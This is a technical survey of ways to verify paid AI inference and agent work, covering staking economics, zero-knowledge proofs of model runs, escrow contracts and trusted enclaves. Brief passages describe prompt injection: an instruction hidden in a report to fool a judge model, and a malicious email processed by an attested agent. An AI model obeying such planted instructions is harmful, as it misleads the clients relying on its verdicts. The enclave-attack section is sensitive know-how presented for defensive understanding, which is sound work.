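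The fixed order made the model only about 1.8% slower. Verde, which gets identical results from different types of chip, took 98% longer with its largest model. A cryptographic proof that the right model produced an answer is far more demanding still. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a prototype that takes 70 to 95 times the plain run. But EigenAI's 1.8% doesn't include checking. Every audit requires at least one more full run, or ten more with a committee of ten.

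### How large the stake must be

Suppose the client pays for a large model, but the operator secretly runs a smaller one and saves $0.80 per request. Let Δ be this saving, *S* the operator's stake, *c* the chance that the request is audited, and α the share of the stake that the operator loses if caught.

1. An honest operator earns its normal profit, *r*.
2. A cheating operator earns *r* + Δ but loses α*S* with probability *c*. On average it earns *r* + Δ − *c*α*S*.
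3. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

cαS ≥ Δ.

If audits check 1% of requests and a caught operator loses half its stake *S*, then 0.01 × 0.5 × *S* must be at least $0.80, so the stake must be at least $160, or 200 times the saving. Alves and colleagues assume that a caught operator also loses what it saved, which lowers the minimum stake to $158.40.

Only audits that can end in a penalty count towards *c*, so a light audit counts only if somebody follows it up with a full challenge. If only half of the frauds found by light audits led to a full challenge, the stake would have to double to $320. Somebody also has to pay for the light audits, or the verifier's dilemma returns. Alves and colleagues suggest small bounties funded by users' fees.

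An operator deciding whether to cheat will consider only the stake that it could lose itself. EigenLayer's total stake therefore matters less here than it might seem, although Alves and colleagues point to the millions of ether behind the system.

### Many requests, one stake

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that the condition above can fail when an operator serves many requests. An operator loses half of its remaining stake each time an audit catches it cheating, so the next penalty is smaller, but cheating on the next request still saves it $0.80.

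The table shows the average outcome for an operator that starts with a $160 stake and cheats on every request.

| Requests | Saved by cheating | Stake lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0 |
| 100 | $80 | $63 | $17 |
| 200 | $160 | $101 | $59 |
| 1,000 | $800 | $159 | $641 |

The operator can never lose more than $160, and it saves that much in its first 200 requests. Expelling operators whose stake falls below a minimum helps, but the expulsion may come late. If the minimum were $16, the operator would not be expelled until its fourth penalty. By then it would have cheated about 400 times on average, saving $320 and losing $150, though it would also lose its future business.

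Let δ be the chance that the operator is still serving requests in the next round. Rearranged, the stricter condition that Shang and colleagues derive is

S ≥ Δ/(cα) + Δδ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the $160 from before. The second is the total the operator could expect to save by cheating on all its later requests. If each request is a round and the operator expects to serve 20 requests (δ = 0.95), it needs a stake of about $175. If it expects to serve 1,000 (δ = 0.999), it needs about $959.

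Shang and colleagues estimate that constant cheating would raise an operator's profit by 5.4% to 8.2% under EigenAI's rules. This theoretical estimate appears too high given their other figures. They calculate that, in a system like EigenAI with a 1% audit rate and 20% of the stake slashed, a stake of about 130 times the reward for one round is enough to deter cheating. They put real stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times that reward, so an operator with such a stake would lose money by cheating constantly.

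However, they treat a whole day as one round, and an operator may answer thousands of requests in a day. If each request were a round and the operator expected to serve 10,000 of them, the same formula would require a stake of about 2,600 times the reward, and some actual stakes would be too small. The danger therefore exists in principle, but its size depends on how many requests one stake has to cover.

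The operator in this model also keeps its fee when an audit finds that it cheated, because the client pays on delivery. An escrow could hold the fee until the challenge window closes, but for a single request with a $2 fee, this would lower the necessary stake only from $160 to $156. A contract would deter cheating more if one proven fraud forfeited all of the operator's pending fees.

The simplest repair is to confiscate the whole stake at the first offence. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, this left every cheating strategy at least 84% worse off than honesty. They don't recommend it, because one mistaken audit would ruin an honest operator. They propose three changes instead:

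- Audits become more frequent for an operator that looks suspicious, for instance because its outputs differ from those of other operators.
- The share slashed depends on the operator's record, and could rise from about 20% to 50% after a proven fraud.
- An operator that asks to withdraw its stake can still lose part of it for the next 200 rounds.

These changes reduced the profit from cheating but did not always remove it. With a basic penalty of 20%, operators that cheated and then left made a small average loss, but the best steady cheating strategy still gained 2.9%. That gain disappeared when the basic penalty rose to 30%. The extra audits also depend on noticing a substitute model. Shang and colleagues could do this with open models of up to 14 billion parameters, but a close enough imitation would not trigger the extra audits.

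### VeriLLM: checking without a full rerun

If audits were faster, there could be more of them, and an operator would need less stake. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a language model's output faster than the model produced it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to finish each before starting the next. A verifier already has the finished text, so it can run all the tokens through the model together. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but a graphics chip does it much faster in bulk.

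Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the work of the original run. Their timings for a model with 7 billion parameters suggest about 2.6%, since checking took 33 milliseconds and the original run took 1,278. Even at that rate, about 39 checks would take as long as one full rerun.

Verifiers compare the internal numbers that the model computes while producing its output. But an operator could write the text with a small model and then run the large model over it once to produce plausible internal numbers, so verifiers also check that the large model would have chosen the same tokens.

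A verifier might still save itself the trouble and approve everything. VeriLLM tries to catch this in three steps:

1. Each verifier runs the check and posts a hash that commits it to its internal numbers.
2. Once the hashes are in, a random draw selects a few positions.
3. Each verifier reveals its numbers at those positions, with proof that they belong to the hash. The contract compares them with the operator's numbers and with those of the other verifiers.

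A verifier that did no work would have to invent its numbers before learning which ones the contract would check. If each invented number had an even chance of passing, the verifier would get through a check of 20 numbers about one time in a million. But the check wouldn't catch a colluding verifier, who could get the numbers from a dishonest operator and commit to them without running anything.

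VeriLLM allows small numerical differences, so its operators and verifiers can use different chips. Wang and colleagues tested it across a graphics card and an Apple computer. With the limits they chose, it caught 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. The blockchain steps for one request used about 798,000 units of gas, roughly ten times as much as a plain approval under ERC-8183. On Optimism, where gas is cheap, this cost about a third of a cent.

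### Collusion and honest mistakes

EigenCloud correctly writes that "a single honest verifier can detect fraud", but under the two-thirds rule, punishing an operator requires more than a third of the committee to report a mismatch. Colluding verifiers therefore need two-thirds of the votes to clear a dishonest operator, but only just over a third to punish an honest one.

Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of all the stake, but their share may be smaller within a committee. Suppose a committee holds two-thirds of all the stake and happens to include every member of a hostile group that holds a quarter of all the stake. If votes are weighted by stake, the group has 37.5% of the committee's votes, enough to take an honest operator's stake. Most of the committee would still have got the same output as the operator, so under the published rules the output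 would be accepted even though the operator lost its stake.

As a last resort, EIGEN token holders can adopt a new version of the token that excludes the colluders. This might deter an attack on the whole network. But nobody would switch tokens over a 100 USDC job, and the new token would not recover USDC that an escrow had already paid out.

In VeriLLM, a committee of verifiers decides by simple majority. If 30% of all verifiers are dishonest, they will form a majority on about 22% of three-member committees and 5% of fifteen-member ones. A rejected operator can appeal once to a larger committee. In one suggested set of payments, an operator gains 6 units if it wins the appeal, loses 10 if it fails and loses 2 if it doesn't appeal. Appealing is then worthwhile only if the operator has a more than 50% chance of winning, which should be true mainly of honest operators. Appeals are less useful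 to a client whose committee has approved bad work, because neither the operator nor the colluding verifiers have reason to request one.

Hardware can also cause wrong verdicts. While testing EigenAI, Alves and colleagues found outputs that differed because of faulty memory. They now require error-correcting memory. Without it, an honest operator with a bad memory chip would be indistinguishable from a dishonest one, since a single wrong byte causes a mismatch.

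EigenAI's verifiers must use the same chip and software as the operator, so a bug in either could give all of them the same wrong output, which the committee would approve unanimously. VeriLLM is less exposed to this because its verifiers can use different hardware, but the tolerance this requires also produces more false alarms.

The false-alarm rate matters because operators handle so many requests. Even after 10,000 matching runs, EigenAI's true rate of accidental mismatches could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If 1% of requests were audited, that rate would produce up to about three mistaken penalties per million requests. VeriLLM's false-alarm rate of 1.9% would produce about 190, before any appeals or outvoting by other verifiers. If each penalty took half the operator's remaining stake, few honest operators would stay.

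### Replaying an agent's job

A single model call is a fixed calculation once the prompt, seed and hardware are settled, but an agent's whole job is not. To produce the dataset and the two-page report, a provider's agent might call a model 60 times and, between calls, run scripts, look up public holidays on a website and check the date.

If the website has changed by the time a verifier repeats the job, the new text goes into the next prompt, and every later call may give a different output. Some steps are also unsafe to repeat. If the agent bought regional price data for 5 USDC, a verifier rerunning the full job would buy it again.

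The verifier therefore has to work from saved copies of what the agent received. EigenAI's requests can already include a hash of outside documents, and Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of calls to other services. A verifier could then confirm that each of the 60 outputs follows from its recorded prompt. But a provider could invent a web page, put it in the log and have the model summarise it, and every output would still match its prompt. The provider's signature wouldn't expose the invented page, because it would show only who made the log.

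Replaying calls also doesn't show whether the provider left anything out. The provider could do the whole job five times and submit only the version with the most flattering figures, and every call in that version would have a valid receipt.

EigenCloud divides verification among several products. EigenAI covers the model calls, EigenDA covers the data the agent used, and EigenCompute covers the agent's own program. At launch, EigenCompute relied on secure hardware, and EigenCloud described protection through staking as a long-term goal.

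Rerunning works better for an evaluator that gives its verdict in one call. The client and the provider could agree in advance on an open model and a prompt for judging the report, and the committee could confirm that the evaluator used both. Alves and colleagues list settling disputes as the first use.

The parties would also have to agree on how to choose the seed. Suppose the model approves a poor report one time in ten, depending on the seed. An evaluator who could try 20 seeds would have an 88% chance of finding one that gives an approval, and a rerun with that seed would confirm it. The contract could prevent this by taking the seed from a block added to the blockchain after the provider delivers the report. But if the provider hides an instruction in the report that tricks the model into approving it, the committee's reruns will reproduce the approval byte for byte.

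## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was run as agreed

A committee that reruns a model has to repeat all the computation and needs a copy of the model's weights, or parameters. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider runs the model once and produces a file that anyone can check without repeating the run. "Zero-knowledge" means that the checker learns only that a statement is true, so the provider can keep its weights private. People used such proofs to sell information years before anyone could apply them to a language model.

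### Buying a key

Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed zero-knowledge contingent payment in 2011. In 2016 Maxwell used it to buy the solution to a large Sudoku puzzle from Sean Bowe for 0.1 bitcoin. The scheme lets a buyer confirm that information is right before seeing it:

1. The seller encrypts the solution with a secret key and sends the buyer the encrypted file and a hash of the key.
2. The seller adds a zero-knowledge proof that the file contains a correct solution and that the key with this hash opens it.
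3. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment on the blockchain. The seller can collect it only by publishing a key with the right hash. If the deadline passes first, the buyer gets a refund.
4. The seller publishes the key to collect the money, and the buyer uses it to open the file.

The client checks the proof off-chain, so the blockchain only has to compare one hash. For the 100 USDC dataset, the proof would show that the encrypted file meets all eight acceptance criteria. This would prevent the client from reading the file and then falsely rejecting it.

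But Bowe could solve the puzzle with little effort, while a provider cleaning a dataset to order spends most of its budget before step 3, when the client can still back out. Locking the money at the start doesn't solve this by itself, since the provider could publish a key without sending a good file. For commissioned work, the contract therefore needs to be able to check the proof itself.

The scheme also had a security flaw. Maxwell and Bowe used a type of proof that depends on public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who knows the secret can forge proofs. They had the buyer generate the parameters, because a forgery would hurt only the buyer. In 2017 Matteo Campanelli, Rosario Gennaro, Steven Goldfeder and Luca Nizzardo showed that a dishonest buyer could generate malformed parameters that made the seller's proof leak parts of the solution, so the buyer might learn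 some of the Sudoku's entries without paying. The four researchers suggested having the seller check the parameters, or having both sides generate them together.

They also noticed that the scheme fails for some services. If a client pays a storage company to show that it still has a backup, the client only wants a valid proof, so once it has one it has no reason to go on to step 3. Their solution was an ambiguous proof, which shows that the company either has the backup or will be unable to collect the payment. The client learns which is true only when the company collects. In 2019 Georg Fuchsbauer broke this version and some of the other repairs, again with an attack in which the buyer tampers with the parameters. A year later, Ky Nguyen, Miguel Ambrona and Masayuki Abe identified a stronger property that rules out Fuchsbauer's attack. Many newer proofs, including the two largest described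 below, rely on hashes and need no secret parameters for a buyer to tamper with.

### What the provider proves about a model

In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs to catch providers that secretly substitute a smaller model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint, like a hash, that also lets it prove facts about the weights later. For each job, it then proves that the committed weights produced the output from the given prompt and seed.

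If the model's weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment from them and check that it matches the company's. If the model is private, the company could have committed to a poor model from the start. The proofs would still show that every client got the same model, which is useful if an independent tester has examined that model.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the time it takes to run a language model goes to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and checking a product can be much faster than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple method for checking matrix products in 1977.

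Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A provider claims that the product *AB* is *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

1. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, *r*. Suppose it is (1, 1).
2. Multiplying *B* by *r* gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15).
3. Multiplying *A* by that result gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93).
4. Multiplying *C* by *r* gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).

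If *C* were correct, the last two results would be equal for every *r*, so the provider is wrong. The check would have missed the error with *r* = (1, 0), which makes both results (19, 43) because the zero cancels the second column. If each entry of *r* is randomly 0 or 1, a wrong product has at most a one in two chance of passing, and 20 tries reduce that chance to about one in a million. Choosing each entry at random from two billion numbers reduces it to one in two billion with a single try.

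For matrices this small, the test takes more multiplications than computing the product directly. But for two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the usual method takes a billion multiplications and the test takes three million.

The provider must not know *r* in advance. If it knew the checker would use (1, 1), it could claim a second row of (44, 49), which is wrong but also adds to 93. When nobody can pick *r* after seeing the answer, both sides can derive it from a hash of the matrices, so that any change to *C* also changes *r*.

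### From one product to a whole model

Freivalds' test still requires the checker to read all three matrices, and a large model has billions of weights. The sum-check protocol avoids this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sum-check, commitments and lookup tables as the three building blocks of proofs about neural networks.

The lower-left entry of the true product, 43, is the sum 3 × 5 + 4 × 7. The numbers 3 and 4 are the values of *a*(*x*) = 3 + *x* when *x* is 0 and 1, and the numbers 5 and 7 are the values of *b*(*x*) = 5 + 2*x*. The provider can prove the sum like this:

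1. It multiplies the two formulas and sends the result, *p*(*x*) = 15 + 11*x* + 2*x*².
2. The checker confirms that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 15 + 28 = 43.
3. The checker picks a random *x*, say 10, and finds that *p*(10) = 325.
4. The provider uses its commitments to prove that *a*(10) = 13 and *b*(10) = 25. Their product is indeed 325.

A provider that claimed 44 would have to send a different formula, such as 15 + 12*x* + 2*x*², which gives 335 when *x* is 10. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of *x*. If the checker picks *x* at random from two billion values, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

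Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. This is a little like the halving game in Truebit, except that here the checker never has to run the program.

A model has many layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The proof starts with the final output and works backwards. Each step replaces a claim about a layer's output with claims about its input and its weights. The last remaining claims are about the prompt, which the checker has, and the weights, which the provider has committed to.

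Between matrix products, a model applies functions that are awkward to express with addition and multiplication, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. The two sides agree on a table of inputs and outputs for these functions, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the table has about 67 million rows, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens uses it 108 billion times.

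These proofs use arithmetic that wraps around at some prime number, as hours do on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2, so a false total could pass if it differed from the true one by exactly seven. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg adds limits that keep every quantity in the model below it. The proof also counts how often the model used each pair in its lookups, and a false pair would count as zero if the number of times it appeared exactly equaled the prime. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches of at most about a billion.

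### The frontier in late 2026

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, December 2025) called such proofs infeasible for models with billions of parameters and said that one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model would take hours to prove. Less than a year later, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces the system, and Pogorelec and Solberg give detailed figures. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and with zkLLM, the leading system of 2024.

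| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | 32.5 billion |
| Longest text proved | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics chip | 2.6 tokens per second | 110 | 41 to 65 |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 to 362 MB |
| Time to check | Seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 40 seconds |
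| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

To compare models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. zkLLM takes 30 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths with its 32.5-billion-parameter model and FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths, counting only active parameters. Faster chips account for some of the improvement. Much of the rest probably comes from calculating with smaller numbers, since zkLLM uses numbers about 256 bits long and Sable mostly uses 31-bit ones.

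A company called Attestable proves 53 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, according to the survey by Xia and colleagues. That is about 0.6 trillionths of a second per parameter for each token, which is in the same range. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, by 12 August 2026, the company had not named its proof system or released anything others could run. An escrow needs a public program to check proofs, so it could not yet have relied on these.

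Other systems run on ordinary processors and handle much smaller models. DeepProve can prove a whole generated text, at up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Gemma 3. GPT-2 is a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the Gemma 3 version has 270 million. Checking a DeepProve proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. zkAgent takes about 0.3 seconds per token to prove GPT-2's output. ZKTorch and Jolt Atlas are meant to let developers prove runs of many kinds of neural network without designing a new proof for each. Some published speeds are only estimates. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, projects its times for GPT-2 on graphics chips from tests of smaller networks on ordinary processors.

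The systems also differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that a single token is the model's top choice to follow the given text. An optional setting covers a whole reply but applies a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would pass as a shorter reply. Sable covers every token, where the model stopped, and any random choices, which come from a seed that the provider didn't pick. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

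### How far this is from a working agent

Model size is no longer the main obstacle, but the strongest models that agents use are private, so only the companies that own them could produce the proofs. A provider that rents one through an API can't. Anthropic tested FlashProve on an open model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Sable also ran out of memory on a text of 32,000 tokens, and an agent that reads several files can easily exceed that length.

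The provider must also run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because chips round decimals differently. This version is slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and it chose a different next token 13.7% of the time. A client who had tested the original would therefore get a different model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving the output of models as companies normally run them, with decimals and random sampling. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and the argument that the proof leaks nothing is still incomplete.

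Suppose a provider uses Qwen2.5-32B for the 100 USDC job and calls it 60 times, with 4,096 tokens per call. Sable generates each proof in 92.5 seconds at a cost of 6.4 cents, so proving all 60 calls would take an hour and a half on one chip and cost $3.84. With 16,384 tokens per call, proving them would take 6.6 hours and cost $16.80, most of the provider's 20 USDC profit. This is affordable for some jobs, but a client would need a good reason to insist on the proofs.

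### Releasing the 100 USDC

Under ERC-8183, the evaluator can be a contract, so a proof could trigger the payment directly:

1. The client names a proof-checking contract as the evaluator and locks 100 USDC. The job's terms include the commitment to the weights, a hash of the prompt and a rule for choosing the seed.
2. The provider runs the model and submits a hash of the report.
3. The provider sends the proof to the contract.
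4. The contract checks that the proof matches the job number, the weights, the prompt, the seed and the report's hash. If it does, the contract approves the job and the escrow pays.

Leaving out any of these would make cheating possible. Without the job number, for example, a provider could collect payment twice with one proof, and without the report's hash, it could submit a proof for one report and deliver another. Sun and colleagues add that the escrow must make payment depend on the check, because recording a valid proof does not protect anyone by itself.

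The difficulty is the size of the proofs. In the ERC-8183 hashing experiment, each additional byte used about 40 units of gas. At that rate, just handling a FlashProve proof would use about 750 million units, about 9,000 times as much as a plain approval. Handling a Sable proof would use at least 5.7 billion.

One remedy is to produce a much smaller proof that the large proof passed its check. Solberg has built part of this for Sable. The hashing would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the original proving time, but the rest of the checking program still has to be converted. The most compact proofs that Ethereum contracts check today are a few hundred bytes long, and checking one uses roughly 200,000 to 300,000 units of gas. These proofs again require secret parameters, which caused trouble in the Sudoku sale. Groups usually generate the parameters together, so that a forger would need the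 cooperation of every member.

The proof could also stay off the blockchain and be accepted unless somebody objects. The two sides could settle a dispute with a Truebit-style game about a single step of the checking program. This would work better than using Truebit for the model itself, because a challenger could check a Sable proof in 19 seconds on one processor core, without a graphics chip or the weights. The client could reasonably be expected to do that for a 100 USDC payment.

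The provider could also prove only a few jobs. Chan and colleagues propose randomly selecting less than 1% of them for proof and using secure hardware and open challenges to cover the rest. At a rate of 1%, the average cost of proving the 60-call job falls from $3.84 to about 4 cents. As with EigenAI's audits, the stake must be large enough to make up for the unchecked jobs. An honest provider that lost its records in a crash could not produce the proof and could lose its stake.

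All these arrangements depend on the checking program being correct, because a bug could let a forged proof release the payment. For FlashProve, Anthropic wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code in daily use all match.

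### Proving a verdict instead

A valid proof shows that the promised model wrote the report. As with Truebit and EigenAI, it doesn't show that the report is correct or that the input was true. Solberg notes that documents the provider adds during the run count as part of the agreed input only if the client can check where they came from.

The parties could instead agree on a judge model, a prompt and a pass mark, and the provider would prove that this judge passed the report, which is closer to what the client cares about. The proof would take one model call instead of 60, so with Sable it might cost 6.4 cents rather than $3.84. The provider could write the report with a private model or hire a person to do it. Nobody could bribe the judge model, as they might bribe a committee. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" can also be a single token, which suits FlashProve's default setting, but its limit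 of 1,024 tokens leaves room for only a short report and little of the data behind it.

If the proof hid the report itself, the parties could combine it with Maxwell's scheme. The provider would send the encrypted report with a proof that the judge had passed it, then publish the key to collect the 100 USDC. The client could no longer read the report for free and then reject it.

But the escrow would then rely on a judge model that sometimes makes mistakes, and a proof would certify a mistaken verdict just as it would a correct one. The whole-number version of the judge may also give different verdicts from the original, so the parties should test the version they will use.

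A dishonest provider could privately try junk reports on a judge with public weights until one passed, as with a published acceptance test, and its proof would be genuine. Chan and colleagues warn that optimising against a fixed judge produces nonsense that scores highly. Keeping the weights private would make this harder, but then only the judge's owner could run it and produce the proof. A provider with a good report would go unpaid whenever the owner failed to respond.

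## Trusted hardware and signed records of what an agent did

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model ran, but producing one takes far longer than running the model. The chip itself can provide evidence with less computation. EigenAI's verifiers already rely on enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), which can run a program without letting the machine's owner read or change its memory. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program, and a contract can check the signature before it pays. Chan and colleagues estimate that using an enclave slows an Nvidia H100 chip by only 15% to 20%.

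### How remote attestation works

The signed statement is called a quote, and the whole process is remote attestation. Suppose the client and provider have agreed on a cleaning program for the dataset, and the provider runs it on Oyster, a service that hosts agents in enclaves. With the tools that Marlin, the company behind Oyster, describes, the job could go like this:

1. Each side builds the program from its source code, using tools that always produce an identical file. Hashing the file and its operating system gives the expected "measurement".
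2. The provider loads the program into an enclave. The hardware measures what it has loaded, so the provider cannot choose the result.
3. The program creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the enclave.
4. The hardware signs a quote containing the measurement, the time, the program's public key and any other data the program adds.
5. A chain of certificates links the key that signed the quote to a root key that everyone knows. Oyster uses Nitro, the enclave system of Amazon Web Services (AWS), so its root key belongs to AWS.
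6. A contract checks the certificates, compares the measurement with the expected one and confirms that the quote is recent. It then records the program's public key.
7. The program cleans the table and signs the job number, a hash of the original table and a hash of the dataset. The contract checks this signature, and the escrow pays.

On Intel's server chips, the root key belongs to Intel. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that an Intel-signed enclave on each machine holds a certification key. This key certifies the attestation keys that sign quotes, so anyone who steals it can create attestation keys that appear genuine.

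Step 6 uses a lot of gas. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, checking a Nitro quote inside an Ethereum contract uses about 63 million units of gas, nearly 800 times as much as a plain approval under ERC-8183. An Intel quote uses 4 to 5 million. The contract therefore checks each enclave's quote once and afterwards needs only that enclave's signatures. Marlin also offers an enclave that checks other enclaves' quotes. A contract can verify Marlin's enclave and then accept its signed results.

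The measurement covers only what the hardware loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if the program later downloads a language model or new instructions. To prove which model it used, the program has to contain a hash of the model's weights and load only weights that match it. As with zero-knowledge proofs, an agent that rents a private model can't do this.

Still, an attested program can record what it receives from outside. If it opens an encrypted connection to a website from within the enclave and signs the reply, the provider cannot insert an invented page, which nothing prevented in EigenAI's replayed logs.

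### A402: no payment without a result

Even when an enclave has run the right program, either the provider has to hand over the result first or the client has to pay first. This problem affects x402, a standard launched in May 2025 that lets agents pay for single web requests. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402 handled more than 100 million payments in its first seven months, worth $24 million in total, an average of about 24 cents each. A provider using x402 does the work before the payment is final, so it may not get paid, and the client pays before receiving the result, so it may get nothing for its money.

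A402 is a proposed replacement that uses enclaves and adaptor signatures. An adaptor signature is a digital signature with a secret number subtracted from it. Real signatures use numbers too large to guess, but suppose the finished signature is 57 and the secret is 17. The provider first sends 40, which is not a valid signature, but the recipient can confirm that adding the right secret would make it one. To collect the payment, the provider must publish 57. Anyone who has the 40 can then subtract it from 57 to get the secret.

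The client starts by locking money on the blockchain, which can cover many requests. An enclave called the vault then acts for the client. Each request goes through four steps:

1. The vault sets aside the price and sends the request to the provider. If no valid reply arrives in time, the money becomes available again.
2. The provider's enclave runs the program, encrypts the result with a secret number and prepares an unfinished signature that depends on the same number. The provider sends both to the vault.
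3. The vault checks the unfinished signature and signs a conditional payment.
4. The provider reveals the secret. The vault decrypts the result for the client and credits the provider. If the vault doesn't respond, the provider can publish the finished signature on the blockchain to collect its money, which also reveals the secret.

In A402, the client has to trust that the provider's enclave ran the program and encrypted the real result, whereas the buyer in Maxwell's similar Sudoku sale received a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file was correct.

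The vault's operator could also block its messages after step 2, leaving the client without a result and the provider without payment. Li and colleagues count this as a fair outcome. The provider loses little when a request takes a fraction of a second, but it would lose much more if it had spent 80 USDC cleaning a dataset.

In a test on one large server with 100 simulated clients, A402 handled up to 2,875 requests per second, and the average request took between 0.34 and 0.37 seconds. Opening and closing a payment channel on Ethereum cost $3.35, however many requests it carried, while 100 payments through x402 cost $95.02. At these prices, A402 becomes cheaper from the fourth request. The comparison assumes that x402 records every payment on Ethereum's main network, so a cheaper blockchain would narrow the gap.

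These results measure the payment system rather than the work, because the provider's enclave waited 0.2 seconds before replying instead of running a real service. Li and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot break the enclaves and exclude known hardware weaknesses from their analysis.

### TessPay and signed web transcripts

Much of an agent's work consists of calls to services on other companies' computers. A provider could save the replies as evidence, but it could also forge them. Most web connections use TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. Both ends of a TLS connection share the same secret keys, so an agent could write a reply itself, encrypt it with those keys and claim that it came from the website.

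TLSNotary prevents an agent from forging a reply by splitting the agent's keys with a second party, the notary, so that the agent can't encrypt or decrypt messages alone. The notary helps with the encryption without seeing the contents and signs a commitment to the transcript. The agent can later reveal the parts that matter and keep its password hidden.

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes an escrow that pays on such evidence. The client first approves the request, the price and the payment terms, and the money goes into escrow. As the agent works, it collects TLSNotary receipts for the instructions it was given, its calls to language models and its use of other services. A group of validators checks the receipts and combines them with any enclave attestations into a bundle called a Proof of Task Execution. The service posts a hash of the bundle on the blockchain. The escrow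 pays if the bundle contains the required proofs and refunds the client if the check fails or time runs out.

The amount of evidence TessPay requires depends on the price. Below $10, it may skip the notary and accept a simpler receipt. Between $10 and $1,000, every transaction needs its own TLSNotary session. Above $1,000, the escrow also requires several notaries or an attestation from an enclave, and waits longer before paying. The 100 USDC job falls in the middle range.

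Suppose the provider's agent looks up public holidays on a website to explain a dip in sales. The transcript would show that a server with that website's certificate returned the list. The list could still be wrong, and the agent could have ignored it when writing the report. As with EigenAI's logs, the bundle could also leave out other calls. If the contract accepted any website, the provider could set up its own and obtain a genuine transcript of whatever it published there. The provider could also forge a transcript with the help of a dishonest notary, which is why TessPay uses several notaries for expensive jobs.

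A transcript is better evidence when the client is paying for the reply itself. If an agent has to order headphones, a receipt from the agreed shop shows that the shop confirmed the order, though not that it delivered them. A provider that rents a private language model can also use a transcript to show that the model's owner returned the text under a particular model name.

Goenka and colleagues report no measurements, so the time and cost of the notary's work are unclear. They recommend running agents in enclaves as a defence against prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in a text to mislead an agent. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the attested program will process a malicious email just as it would any other. In their plans for future work, they acknowledge that yes-or-no proofs might miss "lazy" or "hallucinated" outputs, and suggest adding models that compare the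 result with the client's request.

### Attacks on the hardware

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke enclaves by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. A fourth followed in September 2026. SGX, one of the affected technologies, protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, which behaves like a whole computer. DDR5 is the newer of the two memory types in the table.

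| Attack | Published | Equipment | Affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | A small, low-cost board | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

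All four attacks need physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Earlier researchers estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values and eventually work out a key. Intel accepted this weaker encryption when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Battering RAM and DDRop make the processor use old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare encrypted memory in *DDRop* to a locked notebook without dates or page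 numbers, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing.

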